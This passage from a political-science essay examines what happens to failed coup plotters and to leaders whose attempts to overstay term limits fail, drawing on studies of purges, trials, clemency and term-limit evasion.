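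Zhu concludes that plotters everywhere wait until their odds look good, which would explain why attempts are rare in stable regimes but not much less successful there. But the model includes no measure of what plotters expected. The estimated correlation was 0.71, positive as the theory predicts, but too imprecise to rule out zero (p = 0.445). The second stage also uses only a few hundred attempts, so it could easily miss real influences on success.

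### What harsher penalties should do to the counts

A harsher penalty raises the break-even probability. If plotters respond to it, they should make fewer attempts, and a larger share should succeed because the weaker plots drop out. Suppose would-be plotters' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With a penalty of 5 in the earlier example, the two thirds whose chance is above 33% act, and 67% of them succeed. With a penalty of 20, only the third whose chance is above 67% act, and 83% of them succeed.

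Coup attempts have become rarer, but their success rate has not clearly risen. Powell and Thyne's data contain 123 attempts in the 1960s and 22 in the 2010s, as Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) note in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*. Powell and Thyne found a jump in the success rate after 2003, when 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, but that is a small sample. Their updated totals imply that 18 of 34 attempts (53%) succeeded between 2011 and 2023, assuming no revisions to earlier years.

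Harsher penalties alone therefore don't explain the decline very well. Goemans and Marinov's explanation, that seizing power is now worth less, has the same problem, since a smaller prize also raises the break-even probability. If fewer officers wanted a coup, attempts could fall while the success rate stayed the same. If plotters' odds also became worse, that could hide a deterrent effect.

A direct test would compare how severely governments punished failed plotters with how many officers later attempted coups. The results would be hard to interpret, because the governments most at risk of a coup may also punish most severely. Another approach is to study factors other than punishment that make a failed coup worse for the plotters.

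### Tanks and the cost of a divided army

Choulis and colleagues studied mechanization, the ratio of an army's armoured vehicles to its soldiers. Armour might encourage coups because it lets plotters move quickly, protects them and frightens opponents into giving up. Tanks shelled the presidential palace in Chile in 1973 and occupied the ministries in Greece in 1967, where nobody had the means to resist.

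Choulis and colleagues nevertheless expected armour to make coups rarer, because if the army split, the fighting would be more destructive with armour on both sides. They treat a coup as a coordination game, in which officers want to avoid fighting each other and each tries to join the side he thinks the others will join. Both sides had armour in Afghanistan in 1990, when General Tanai's tank brigade fought the armoured units of a paramilitary police force in the capital.

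Tanks also make surprise difficult. Armies usually keep them outside the capital, so loyal troops can see them coming and civilians can get in their way. Civilians put up barricades against them in Moscow in 1991 and blocked the gates of bases in Turkey in 2016, which kept many tanks from leaving. Plotters in Ghana in 1966 attacked the president's residence with infantry instead, to avoid detection.

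Officers also tend to know how many vehicles each unit has, so plotters can't easily bluff that resistance is hopeless. And because plotters have to plan in secret, they can't be sure who will join them. The more damage a split in the military would do, the safer it looks to leave the government alone.

To test this against the opposite prediction, Choulis and colleagues assembled data on 6,153 country-years between 1979 and 2019, of which 155 had at least one coup attempt. They measured the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers on a logarithmic scale. They took figures for odd-numbered years from the *Military Balance*, a regular survey of the world's armed forces, and filled in the even years by averaging. Their fullest model controls for military spending, type of regime, income, economic growth, population, armed conflict, non-violent campaigns and the time since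 the last coup.

Countries with more mechanized armies had fewer coup attempts. As mechanization rises from zero to about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, a level that a quarter of the observations exceed, the estimated chance of an attempt in a given year falls from 3.5% to 1.8%. At the highest level of mechanization, it is about 0.6%. The effect was negative in all five main models and held in many further checks, including one that allowed for the possibility that the risk of a coup influences how many tanks a government buys.

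A technology can apparently give soldiers more force without making coups more common. However, knowing how mechanized an army is adds little to coup forecasts. Choulis and colleagues ran ten rounds of tests on data held back from the model, scoring forecasts on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Including mechanization raised the average score from 0.817 to 0.822, but made the forecasts worse in three of the ten rounds.

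The study comes closer to testing deterrence than the coup counts do, but it doesn't measure punishment. Choulis and colleagues' argument is about the harm involved in carrying out a coup, such as bloodshed between units, which they distinguish from the consequences of a failed coup. For an officer who dreads a civil war or might die in the fighting, a bloodier failure increases L in the break-even formula. But if tanks are easy to spot and block, they also lower his chance of success. Either effect could reduce the number of attempts.

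Choulis and colleagues found that mechanization had no effect on whether attempts succeeded, which seems to favour the explanation based on costs. This is less certain because, if mechanization made coups harder, the plotters with the worst prospects would not attempt them, and the success rate among the rest might not change. Choulis and colleagues used a two-stage model to address this selection problem, but such models depend on assumptions about what leads people to attempt a coup.

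Another possible explanation is that well-equipped officers are more content. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys" such as tanks and aircraft to keep them happy and busy. The effect of mechanization remained after Choulis and colleagues controlled for military spending, which counts against this explanation. But the spending figures don't separate pay from equipment, and officers may value new tanks for their own sake.

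A more serious limitation is that mechanization changes slowly, so the study relies heavily on comparing different countries rather than the same country before and after it bought tanks. Countries that buy a lot of armour may differ from others in ways the study didn't control for. Choulis and colleagues also had no data on which units held the vehicles or where they were based. A ruler who gives most of his tanks to loyal troops near the capital may deter coups because rebels would probably lose, whatever the consequences of failure.

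## What happened to people who plotted coups and failed

Most people who lead a failed coup survive the attempt. Afterward, some are executed or serve long prison sentences, while others go into exile or lose only their jobs. Researchers have studied these penalties much less than the coups themselves, and the two worldwide estimates that scholars cite are harder to interpret than they seem.

### The 60% and 40% estimates

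De Bruin and Sullivan (2025), in *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election*, cite an estimate that governments imprisoned or executed slightly over 60% of the conspirators in all failed coups between 1950 and 2010. *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account* (TPM, September 2025) cites an estimate that 40% of conspirators receive relatively light punishment. The two figures probably come from the same estimate, since they add up to about 100%.

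None of these writers names the study behind the figures. The most likely source is *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018), which uses a dataset built to measure the level of punishment associated with a failed coup attempt. That description suggests that they scored each coup rather than following each conspirator. If so, the 60% is a share of coups, and the later writers turned it into a share of people. The years also match those of Powell and Thyne's original list, which has 230 failed attempts, so the estimate may mean that prison or execution followed about 138 of them.

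The share of failed coups that lead to prison can differ from the share of participants who are imprisoned, and the difference matters to anyone considering a coup. Imagine ten failed coups with 20 participants each. After six of them, the government imprisons the two ringleaders and dismisses the other 18. After the remaining four, it only dismisses people. Someone goes to prison after 60% of the coups, but only 6% of the participants are imprisoned. The share of participants imprisoned could also be the higher of the two, if governments jailed everyone in the largest plots and were lenient after small ones.

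The consequences of a single event can also vary among the people involved, and a dataset with one score per coup would not show that variation. After supporters of Brazil's defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed the country's main federal buildings in January 2023, police detained about 2,100 people. By November 2024, according to De Bruin and Sullivan, courts had convicted 265 people of related crimes, and the new president had replaced more than 100 military officers whom Bolsonaro had appointed.

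It is also unclear what counts as light punishment. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* describes a purge as a sequence that can stop at different points. The dictator first expels his target, which may be enough to end the threat and leaves the person free but obscure. He may then exile, imprison or kill the target. Many coup backers lose only their rank or post, according to the TPM article, but governments also favor exile because it discourages the plotters' supporters from mobilizing. If the 40% is everyone whom the government neither jailed nor executed, it includes exiles who lost their homes and careers. It might also include plotters whom loyal troops killed during the attempt, such as Christian Malanga, who died in a shootout in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2024.

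Even with these doubts, the estimate is useful for the break-even calculation, which so far has assumed that every failed plotter loses the same amount. Suppose that a plotter loses 20 if punished severely, as before, and 2 if punished lightly. With a 60% chance of severe punishment and a 40% chance of light punishment, the expected loss from failure is 12.8. For a plotter who values success at 10 and would be safe if he did nothing, the break-even probability of success falls from 67% to 56%. If half of the severely punished plotters later win a reprieve that cuts their loss to 5, it falls to 45%, which is slightly below the overall success rate of about 50% but far above the 29% rate for combat officers.

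The average also hides differences between kinds of coup. In democracies, leaders who fail in a self-coup are most often impeached and removed, as Abdurrahman Wahid was in Indonesia in 2001 and Pedro Castillo was in Peru in 2022. The political scientists writing for TPM name only one such leader who kept his office, El Salvador's Nayib Bukele. Chin and Wright's earlier article named only Balaguer, so researchers evidently disagree about how to classify these few cases. Plotters whose cases never reach an independent court often fare worse than those who get a proper trial. Military tribunals and "people's courts" have sentenced plotters to death, and some governments have executed them without trial.

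### Severe purges and longer rule

Rulers may punish plotters harshly because it helps them stay in power. Easton and Siverson asked why some leaders who survive a coup attempt last much longer than others. They expected survivors to purge known and potential rivals, which would remove some future plotters and frighten the rest. They found that authoritarian leaders who carried out more severe purges tended to stay in power longer, while democratic leaders gained no advantage from purging.

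They also found that changes in military spending did not lengthen a leader's tenure. In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler can replace generous rewards with heavier punishment, or the reverse. If a severe purge lengthens a surviving ruler's tenure and extra money for the army doesn't, he has a good reason to choose the purge.

However, the rulers who purge most severely may already have been secure. Sudduth found that dictators purge when the danger of a coup is low, and such a dictator would probably last longer than most even if he spared everyone. Part of the link between severity and tenure could therefore reflect the ruler's strength rather than the effect of the purge. If so, the heaviest penalties would follow failed attempts against strong rulers, whom plotters were least likely to defeat.

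### Trials and detention in seven African countries

The most detailed evidence about individuals comes from *Strategies of Repression* (Shen-Bayh 2018), which identifies 2,563 people whom governments accused of plotting between 1957 and 1994. They lived in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia, all former British colonies with legal systems based on English common law. Shen-Bayh uses "coup plot" for any unsuccessful conspiracy to overthrow a regime, so the data cover both failed attempts and plots that the authorities say they stopped in advance.

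African governments rarely published records of how they treated alleged conspirators, and even the official law reports left out treason cases. Shen-Bayh therefore used newspapers and the files that British officials kept on their former colonies, some of which were secret for up to fifty years. The database draws on more than 2,000 British documents and 5,000 press reports, and includes only people mentioned in at least two sources. Coverage still depends on where Britain had investments and expatriates, and on when foreigners became interested in political prisoners.

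The great majority of the accused were either tried or detained without trial. Deportation and execution were much less common. Many courts sentenced plotters to death, but far fewer people were executed than the law allowed.

Whether an accused person got a trial depended largely on his relationship to the regime. Shen-Bayh counts ruling-party officials and soldiers as insiders and members of opposition groups as outsiders. The estimated chance of a trial was over 90% for insiders and 18% for outsiders. Among insiders, it was close to 100% for soldiers and about 60% for party officials. Politicians who had left the ruling party for the opposition had a 15% chance, about the same as people who had always been in opposition. The gap between insiders and outsiders remained after Shen-Bayh controlled for country, year and whether the regime was military or civilian.

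Shen-Bayh argues that violence against insiders is risky for the ruler. Soldiers and party officials will readily help him repress an opposition party, because it threatens them all. But they may disagree about whether a colleague is guilty, and some might benefit if the colleague's plot succeeded. In Uganda in 1977, two of Idi Amin's ministers and an archbishop died in a suspicious car crash, and other officials defected or fled. A year later, a similar crash injured Amin's vice president and set off a mutiny.

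A public trial lets the ruler punish an insider with less risk of a revolt. Everyone in the regime hears the same account, that the plotter rebelled, failed and was punished, and knows the others have heard it too. In the models of Apolte and of Boix and Svolik, potential rebels have to guess how many others would join them. A trial that makes everyone else look loyal lowers that guess, and so deters people who dislike the ruler as much as the defendant did.

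### Why so many convicted plotters were pardoned

The trial can have this effect before the sentence begins, and rulers often reduced the sentence afterwards. Shen-Bayh counts two forms of clemency: commutations, which usually replaced a death sentence with prison, and pardons, which brought early release.

| | Imprisoned | Granted clemency | Clemency as a share of those imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
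| Tried | 956 | 686 | 72% |
| Never tried | 1,151 | 79 | 7% |

On these figures, people who went through a trial were about ten times as likely to have their punishment reduced. But the 72% overstates a defendant's chance of clemency, because it leaves out defendants who were never in prison, such as any whom the court acquitted. The four counts also add up to 2,872, more than the 2,563 people in the study, so they must overlap, presumably because many prisoners later received pardons. About 30% of all the people in the study received some form of clemency.

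Commutations and pardons both count as clemency, but a commutation is a much smaller relief. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah had several senior politicians tried twice over a plot to kill him, under two different chief justices, until he got the convictions he wanted in 1964. He then commuted all the death sentences to prison terms. In Sierra Leone, the Supreme Court sentenced Brigadier David Lansana and several others to death in 1970, and a year later President Siaka Stevens pardoned and released six of them, including Lansana.

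The comparison with people who never went on trial is less reliable. Shen-Bayh warns that secret detentions are probably underreported, and releases from them may also have left little trace. Rulers might also have been more likely to put people on trial if they already meant to forgive them. An officer with powerful relatives or a loyal regiment could be awkward to execute and useful to win back, so would probably get both a trial and a pardon.

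The figures suggest that officers, who make up most coup plotters, were very likely to be taken to court after a failed plot and quite likely to avoid the full sentence. Opposition politicians, whose plots usually fall outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, more often faced detention with little prospect of clemency. But the seven countries may not be typical. Shen-Bayh chose them for their similar colonial and legal histories, and left out Nigeria, for example, because its conflicts between insiders and outsiders led to civil war.

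These results seem at odds with Easton and Siverson's finding that severe purges help dictators survive. Both could be true if a ruler protects himself by removing many people from the army and the cabinet, then releases some of them from prison once they no longer command anyone. Shen-Bayh argues that a ruler can even benefit from giving a pardoned insider his old job back, since someone who has been tried for treason is likely to be more submissive.

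### Accused people who may never have plotted

Rulers sometimes invent plots, so many of the 2,563 people accused may have been innocent. Shen-Bayh accepts this, but argues that even an invented plot shows whom the ruler feared, and that the repression that followed was real.

This is a sound reason to include alleged plots in a study of repression, but including them makes the data a less reliable guide to how real plotters are punished. Innocent people may have received more clemency than real plotters because they posed less of a threat, or heavier sentences if the ruler invented the charge to get rid of them.

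The trials don't help to separate the two groups. At a 1971 trial in Kenya, the accused had no lawyers, and several confessed and begged President Jomo Kenyatta for forgiveness. *When persecution becomes prosecution* (Shen-Bayh, 2022) argues that the guilty verdicts were predictable by design, because a trial whose result everyone knows in advance shows that the ruler's enemies always lose.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make loyalty less safe. Suppose an officer who does nothing has a 10% chance of being charged with an invented plot and losing 20. His best alternative to a coup is then worth −2 instead of 0, and his break-even probability drops from 67% to 60%. A ruler who also punishes loyal officers can therefore have a frightening record of punishment and still give his officers less reason to stay loyal.

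More recent records have a different weakness. Shen-Bayh notes that treason and sedition trials seem to have become less common than corruption cases since democracy spread in the late twentieth century, perhaps because of international scrutiny. If a government now jails a suspected plotter for fraud, a dataset of coup trials will not include the case.

### Cabinet ministers after a failed coup

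Losing a post is a lighter penalty than prison, but it affects more people. Laure Bokobza and four co-authors studied purges among more than 23,000 cabinet ministers in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016. According to a replication by Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues for the Institute for Replication, the study first tests whether a failed coup increases the number of ministers a dictator removes. It then follows individual ministers from year to year to find out which of them he targets.

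Bokobza and her co-authors found that dictators purge more ministers after a failed coup. High-ranking ministers and those in strategic posts such as defence were more likely to be purged, while loyal and long-serving ministers tended to stay, according to the summary of the results in *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023).

This pattern suggests that a minister's position can matter as much as his conduct. A defence minister controls people who could carry out the next coup, so the ruler may dismiss him whether or not he was involved in the last one. A failed plot can therefore harm the plotters' friends and patrons who took no part. A minister who hears of a plot is in a similar position to an officer who expects a purge. He might lose his job if the plot fails even though he stayed out of it, so he has a reason either to join it or to report it.

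The study covers only the top of the government, so it has no data on what happened to plotters outside the cabinet, such as a captain who led his company to the radio station.

### How a failed coup strengthens the ruler

A failed coup also tends to leave the ruler more powerful. Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that any coup, successful or not, temporarily makes it harder for the rest of the elite to coordinate against the dictator, giving him a chance to consolidate his position. Koga reports strong support for this from data on military purges. Those data closely match the data in Sudduth's later article, so the two works should not count as independent evidence.

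A failed coup might strengthen the ruler for several reasons. The attempt exposes opponents the ruler could not previously identify. Elites who stayed out of it learn that a rival faction nearly replaced them, so they may accept stronger protection for the ruler because it also protects them. The threat of another coup also becomes less credible once the people most willing to carry one out have tried and failed.

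Political scientists measure dictators' personal power on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines eight indicators, such as whether the ruler personally controls the security services, promotes officers for loyalty and decides appointments to high office. Between 1946 and 2010, a dictator's score rose by an average of about 0.01 in a year without a coup attempt, but by 0.06 in a year when he survived one. In a statistical model of the three years on either side of a failed coup, the score fell slightly beforehand, then rose from 0.37 to 0.50 within two years. Most of the increase came from tighter control of the security forces. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than for the initial jump.

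In the early 1970s, Muammar Gaddafi governed Libya with a council of twelve officers and had given up some of his formal posts. After several council members and other officers failed to overthrow him in 1975, he reduced the council to five members and then abolished it in 1977. He also put members of his own tribe in sensitive army and security positions.

In Kenya, Kenyatta faced street protests in 1965 when he tried to postpone local elections. Less than a month after the verdicts in the 1971 trial, he announced a two-year postponement and met little resistance. His party declared him president for life in 1974. The failed or alleged plot seems to have helped him postpone the elections, but it doesn't fully explain the weaker resistance. Other things had changed since 1965, including the government's ban on the main opposition party in 1969.

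Dictators who survived a coup have, on average, gained personal power. Some scholars expect such rulers to share power instead, to remove the grievances behind the coup, and this may happen in some countries.

A failed coup may also set the plotters back by speeding up the ruler's accumulation of power, even if that accumulation was why they opposed him. Counts of prison sentences don't include this setback. As in Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler with more power of his own can survive the desertion of more allies. The next plot therefore needs more people, at a time when the survivors of the last one are in prison or out of the army.

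### Whether failed plotters can try again

Punishment doesn't always prevent another attempt. De Bruin and Sullivan point out that a purged officer loses the weapons and troops he would need for a second coup, while a politician removed from office may keep his main resource, popular support. Few constitutions explicitly bar failed coup plotters from running for election, and such bans can be hard to enforce.

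Some officers have also recovered from failed coups. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana within weeks of a failed attempt in May 1979, and Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency six years after he was jailed for his. According to TPM, failed coup leaders who escape punishment are more likely to return to politics than those who are punished. This may be because prison and exile work, but it may also be because the plotters with the most support are the hardest to punish and would be the most likely to return anyway.

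These examples show that plotters who fail can sometimes try again. If a plotter has a reasonable chance of surviving, winning a pardon and making another attempt, the loss L should be reduced by the value of that second chance. But Rawlings and Chávez are famous because they succeeded later, and a list of well-known former plotters will leave out nearly everyone who came out of prison with no regiment and no followers.

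### Allies whom successful plotters purged

Winning doesn't make plotters safe either. People who help a dictator take power have shown him they are willing to overthrow a ruler, and they have a strong claim to share the rewards. Goldring and Matthews studied what happened to them under dictators who took power in coups that replaced the whole ruling group. Their data cover 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and party politburos, between 1948 and 2000.

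Someone counts as a key plotter if he played a major part in planning or carrying out the coup. In Iraq in 1968, for example, General Hardan al-Tikriti qualifies because he led the capture of the prime minister, but Saddam Hussein does not because he had only a small supporting role. A plotter counts as purged only if the dictator expelled him from the ruling body and from every other post that carried political power, so demotions are excluded.

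| Members of the ruling body | Number | Purged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military or security, key plotters | 82 | 14 | 17.1% |
| Military or security, others | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Civilians, key plotters | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Civilians, others | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |

Among soldiers and security officials, key plotters were about five times as likely to be purged as their colleagues. Goldring and Matthews argue that dictators who come to power this way generally avoid removing soldiers and security officials, because they depend on them to deal with popular unrest and foreign enemies, but that a proven conspirator is dangerous enough to be an exception. Goldring and Matthews had expected civilian key plotters to fare worst, but there were only nine, five of them from Czechoslovakia, so their 11% purge rate is weak evidence.

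The difference among military and security members remained after controlling for the length of their service, the number of people in the ruling body, recent failed coups and other factors, but the key result was significant only at the 90% level. Goldring and Matthews also chose their 32 cases for variety and good sources rather than at random, though dropping any one case changed the results little.

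Some allies suffered more than removal from office. President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed al-Tikriti after Saddam Hussein convinced him that the general was planning a coup. Al-Tikriti went into exile, and an assassin killed him in Kuwait a year later. Another leader of the 1968 coup, General Salih Ammash, went abroad as an ambassador. In 1979, Hussein forced al-Bakr himself to resign.

A 17% chance of a purge still matters much less to a plotter than the penalty for failure. If a purge would wipe out the value of success, that chance lowers V from 10 to 8.3, which raises the break-even probability from 67% to 71% when L is 20. If a purge would also leave him 5 worse off, as exile did in the earlier examples, the break-even probability is about 73%. The 17% figure may understate the danger, because Goldring and Matthews stop following people once the first dictator leaves office. A junta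 member shot by the next coup-makers would not appear in the data as purged.

The leader of the coup faces risks of his own, and the evidence on how soon they arise is mixed. Goldring and Matthews contrast two findings. Londregan and Poole found earlier that a successful coup raises the likelihood of another for up to six years, while Sudduth found that a leader who has just taken power by coup is temporarily less likely to fall to one. These could both be true if the new ruler is fairly safe in his first months, while his allies still support him, and the danger grows as he begins to exclude them.

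### Why data on rulers can't replace data on plotters

Researchers have much better records of rulers than of plotters. The best-known source is Archigos, a dataset of political leaders. It records removals by coup, rebellion, foreign intervention and other irregular methods, so Powell (2017) uses it to examine how autocrats are most likely to lose power. Zhu counts about 145 irregular exits in Archigos between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them by coup. Powell and Thyne list many more successful coups over a similar period.

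Records of what happens to leaders after they lose power are a poor guide to what a coup plotter risks. Rulers who lose power by force often face death, prison or exile, but most of them are the targets of successful coups. The records include only the plotters who won, and omit an officer whose coup collapses on the first night because he never governed.

Deposed rulers and failed coup plotters could have very different fates. A deposed president may have foreign friends who will take him in, and his successor may be glad to see him leave. A captain whose coup fails has fewer protectors, but he may also be too unimportant to execute. A ruler's death or exile also doesn't show what he would have suffered if his own coup had failed years earlier, because he may since have made new enemies who want to punish him for crimes he committed in office.

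A few failed plotters enter the records later because they eventually took power. Using them to estimate the consequences of failure would make the problem worse, because all of them, like Rawlings and Chávez, survived their failures and went on to govern.

Data on rulers are more useful for studying self-coups and incremental power-seeking, because the people who attempt these already hold office. Those who fail appear in the data whether they stay in office, resign or go to prison.

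## What happened after incremental steps failed

Most failed incremental steps go unrecorded, but attempts to stay in office beyond a constitutional term limit are hard to hide, so researchers have better records of them. These attempts attract more opposition than most steps, so failing at one probably has worse consequences for the leader than an ordinary failure does.

### Attempts to get around term limits

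*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 234 presidential terms that expired in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018. It found 60 attempts to get around the limit, about one for every four expiring terms. Six aimed to benefit a past or future president rather than the one in office. None of the presidents openly ignored the constitution. Most tried to amend it, and the others used methods that were at least arguably legal.

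| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Installing an ally and governing through him | 6 | 2 |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

A third of the attempts failed, and asking for less didn't make failure less likely. All 16 amendments to abolish term limits passed, while 11 of the 15 that would have allowed an extra term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because presidents who can abolish the limit do so, while those who are less sure of their support ask for one more term.

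The bolder amendments' perfect record is also partly due to how the dataset counts cases. In Malawi in July 2002, a proposal to abolish the term limit for President Bakili Muluzi fell three votes short of the required two-thirds majority. His supporters then made a milder proposal for one extra term, which also failed. The dataset contains no failed attempt at abolition, so it presumably treats the two proposals as a single bid for an extra term.

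Twelve of the 15 failed amendments met resistance that the president had not expected. People in authoritarian countries often hide their opinions, so a ruler can overestimate his support. A small protest can then grow quickly once people see that others share their views. A term-limit amendment also gives opponents who agree on little else something to unite against, which Bermeo found missing from most gradual changes. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court that stopped a president, and courts contributed to 30% of the successful attempts.

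### How the presidents who failed left office

Versteeg and colleagues asked how each president tried to stay in office, how the public responded and why some attempts failed. Their questions don't cover what happened to the presidents afterwards, but the later careers of several are well known.

| President | What stopped him | How he left office |
|---|---|---|
| Frederick Chiluba, Zambia, 2001 | His own party | End of term |
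| Bakili Muluzi, Malawi, 2002–03 | Public opposition and rebels in his party | End of term |
| Olusegun Obasanjo, Nigeria, 2006 | His own party | End of term |
| Álvaro Uribe, Colombia, 2010 | The Constitutional Court | End of term |
| Blaise Compaoré, Burkina Faso, 2014 | Protests, then the army | Forced to resign |
| Horacio Cartes, Paraguay, 2017 | Protests | End of term |

Five of the six leaders stayed in office after their step failed. Cartes did so even though the protests against him were nearly as violent as those in Burkina Faso. Demonstrators burned part of the Congress building in Asunción, and one protester died. Cartes wrote to the archbishop that he was giving up his plan to run again, and he handed over to an elected successor in 2018. In Burkina Faso, prominent allies had already deserted Compaoré, and the army then forced him out. The loyalty of soldiers and allies may matter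 more to a leader's survival in office than the size of the protests.

One ejection in six is 17%, but the sample is tiny and consists of cases that attracted attention. The full set of 15 failed amendments allows a rough upper limit. Of the 12 presidents who met unexpected resistance, four backed down quickly and eight pressed on, often by harassing their opponents. Those eight include Compaoré, who was ejected, and Cartes and Muluzi, who were not. If the four who backed down kept their posts, which seems likely, at most five others were ejected. That would mean between one and six of the 15 failures ended in ejection, or 7% to 40%.

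The risk per failed step is probably lower than the risk per failed bid. Cartes had already tried to amend the constitution in 2016 and backed off for lack of support, and Muluzi also failed twice. The six presidents in the table therefore made at least eight failed attempts, and only one of those attempts led to a president losing office.

Some of the failures that harmed presidents least are also missing from the data. Jerry Rawlings admitted that he had wanted to stay on as president of Ghana, but said he never pursued it because he knew it would fail. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably don't count this as an attempt. For other informal proposals, they considered whether the president had taken concrete steps and whether the idea had caused unrest. A president who floated a third term and dropped it before anyone protested would probably not appear.

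A leader can also lose office because a step succeeds. President Mamadou Tandja of Niger dissolved the court that opposed his third term and held a referendum that let him stay in office. The army overthrew him in 2010, and Zhu cites the coup as a rare example of one with a genuine claim to serve the national interest. The step-by-step model leaves out this danger because it assumes only failed steps can lead to removal.

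### Chávez's second referendum

Versteeg and colleagues record one result for each expiring term, so a president who loses once and wins later should appear only as a success. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela fits that description. In December 2007, voters rejected his referendum on 69 constitutional changes, including the abolition of presidential term limits, by about 51% to 49%. Chávez conceded within hours and said he had failed only "for now".

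The constitution barred anyone from resubmitting a rejected reform during the same presidential term. Chávez's allies in the National Assembly avoided this rule by proposing an amendment, which the constitution treats as a separate procedure. They also narrowed the proposal to term limits but extended it to governors, mayors and legislators, which gave those officials their own reasons to support it. In February 2009 about 55% of voters approved the change. Chávez won another term in 2012 and was still president when he died in March 2013.

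He had used the same words, "for now", when he surrendered on television after his failed coup in 1992. That failure put him in prison for two years and ended his army career. The referendum defeat set him back 14 months and delayed his other proposals, some of which he later enacted by decree. The comparison is unusually direct because both failures happened to the same man, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method, since he was a lieutenant colonel in 1992 and a president with a loyal legislature in 2007.

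Muluzi's second attempt went much worse than Chávez's, although he too had lost narrowly and come back with a more modest request. Opposition parties that had supported the first proposal refused to support the second. Businessmen who hoped for government contracts from a new president joined the churches, civil society groups and foreign donors already opposing Muluzi. The bill never came out of committee.

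A leader who survives a failed attempt can try again, but the next attempt may be less likely to succeed. Chávez learned from his defeat which parts of the package to drop. After Muluzi's defeat, his opponents knew they could beat him.

### Poland's retired judges

In Poland, the effective resistance came from a court outside the country. The governing party, Law and Justice, lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 and applied the change to sitting judges from July 2018. The law would have removed more than a third of them, including the Supreme Court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose constitutional term ran until 2020. Judges who wanted to stay had to ask Poland's president for permission.

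In October 2018 the European Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law until it had ruled on the case. Parliament voted in November to reinstate the judges, and President Andrzej Duda signed the reversal in December. The government stayed in office, and Law and Justice kept its majority in the lower house in the October 2019 election.

The party gave up only this measure. It kept its earlier changes to the council that nominates judges, and a few months after the election it passed a law that made judges easier to discipline. It also achieved one of the abandoned measure's main effects by waiting. When Gersdorf's term ended in 2020, Duda replaced her with Małgorzata Manowska, who had been a deputy justice minister in an earlier Law and Justice government.

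Both walk-backs did little harm to the people who made them, but neither should be treated as typical. Chávez's party and Law and Justice were both strong, and each won the next election after its defeat. A weaker government might have lost its majority over the same dispute.

### Zhu's data on leaders who overstay

Zhu covers a longer period, from 1945 to 2024, and a wider range of methods. The attempts to overstay include legal-looking changes, such as allowing re-election, and open violations, such as cancelling an election or refusing to accept defeat. Zhu's data therefore mix incremental steps with self-coups, whereas Goldsmith separates self-coups from incremental takeovers.

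Of the 110 attempts in 73 countries, 87 (79%) succeeded and 23 failed. Changing the rules in advance succeeded much more often than defying a result. Abolishing term limits worked all 14 times and delaying elections worked all nine times, while only one of the four leaders who refused to accept an election result stayed in power.

Zhu also codes what happened to leaders who failed, separating those who lost power from those who completed their original term. This comes close to measuring the risk of ejection directly, but the total of 23 failures combines the two outcomes. Zhu's account of Latin America suggests that completing the term was common there. Presidents in the region often won one extra term, and most who then failed to win another accepted the result. Carlos Menem of Argentina, for example, secured the right to one re-election in 1994. He later argued that his first term should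 not count because it had begun under the old constitution, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in March 1999.

Zhu finds that leaders who successfully overstayed remained in power for about 11 years on average after their original term should have ended, while leaders who came to power in coups lasted about 5.7 years on average. After accounting for economic conditions, political violence, population and the leader's age, Zhu estimates that coup leaders faced 2.23 times the overstayers' risk of forcible removal at any given moment.

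This gap doesn't measure the benefit of choosing the slower method. A leader who reaches the end of his first term has already survived the years in which many coup leaders fall. Both groups also include only leaders who lasted at least six months. The study counts a leader as ousted if he fell to a coup, an assassin or pressure to resign, but not if he lost an election, so overstayers who were voted out don't add to the estimated risk.

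Zhu infers that other incumbents may imitate overstaying because it brings leaders large rewards and little harm. The rewards are better documented than the harm, because the tenure comparison leaves out everyone who failed. The success rate alone could explain many attempts. If the prize is still valued at 10 and the leader would be safe in retirement, a 79% chance of success justifies the attempt unless the penalty for failure exceeds about 38, almost twice the 20 used earlier for death or long imprisonment. A leader with those odds might therefore go ahead even if the penalty for failure were severe.

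The timing is also ambiguous. Attempts to overstay became more common after the Cold War, which could mean that leaders were copying one another. It could also mean that more presidents had term limits to break, since many African countries introduced term limits and multi-party elections in the 1990s, as Zhu points out.

### Prosecution after leaving office

A leader who finishes his term may still go to prison later. *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice* (Da Ros and Gehrke, 2026) examines convictions of former leaders by ordinary civilian courts in their own countries. Since 1946, only eleven former heads of government have been convicted for coups or self-coups. Most of these convictions came after a successful coup, when the resulting regime had collapsed.

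Jorge Serrano of Guatemala fled in 1993 when the army withdrew its support for his self-coup, and he never faced trial. Indonesia's Abdurrahman Wahid was never tried either. South Korea convicted Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo for the 1979 coup but pardoned them about a year later, and Bolivia's Supreme Court overturned the verdict against Jeanine Áñez in 2025.

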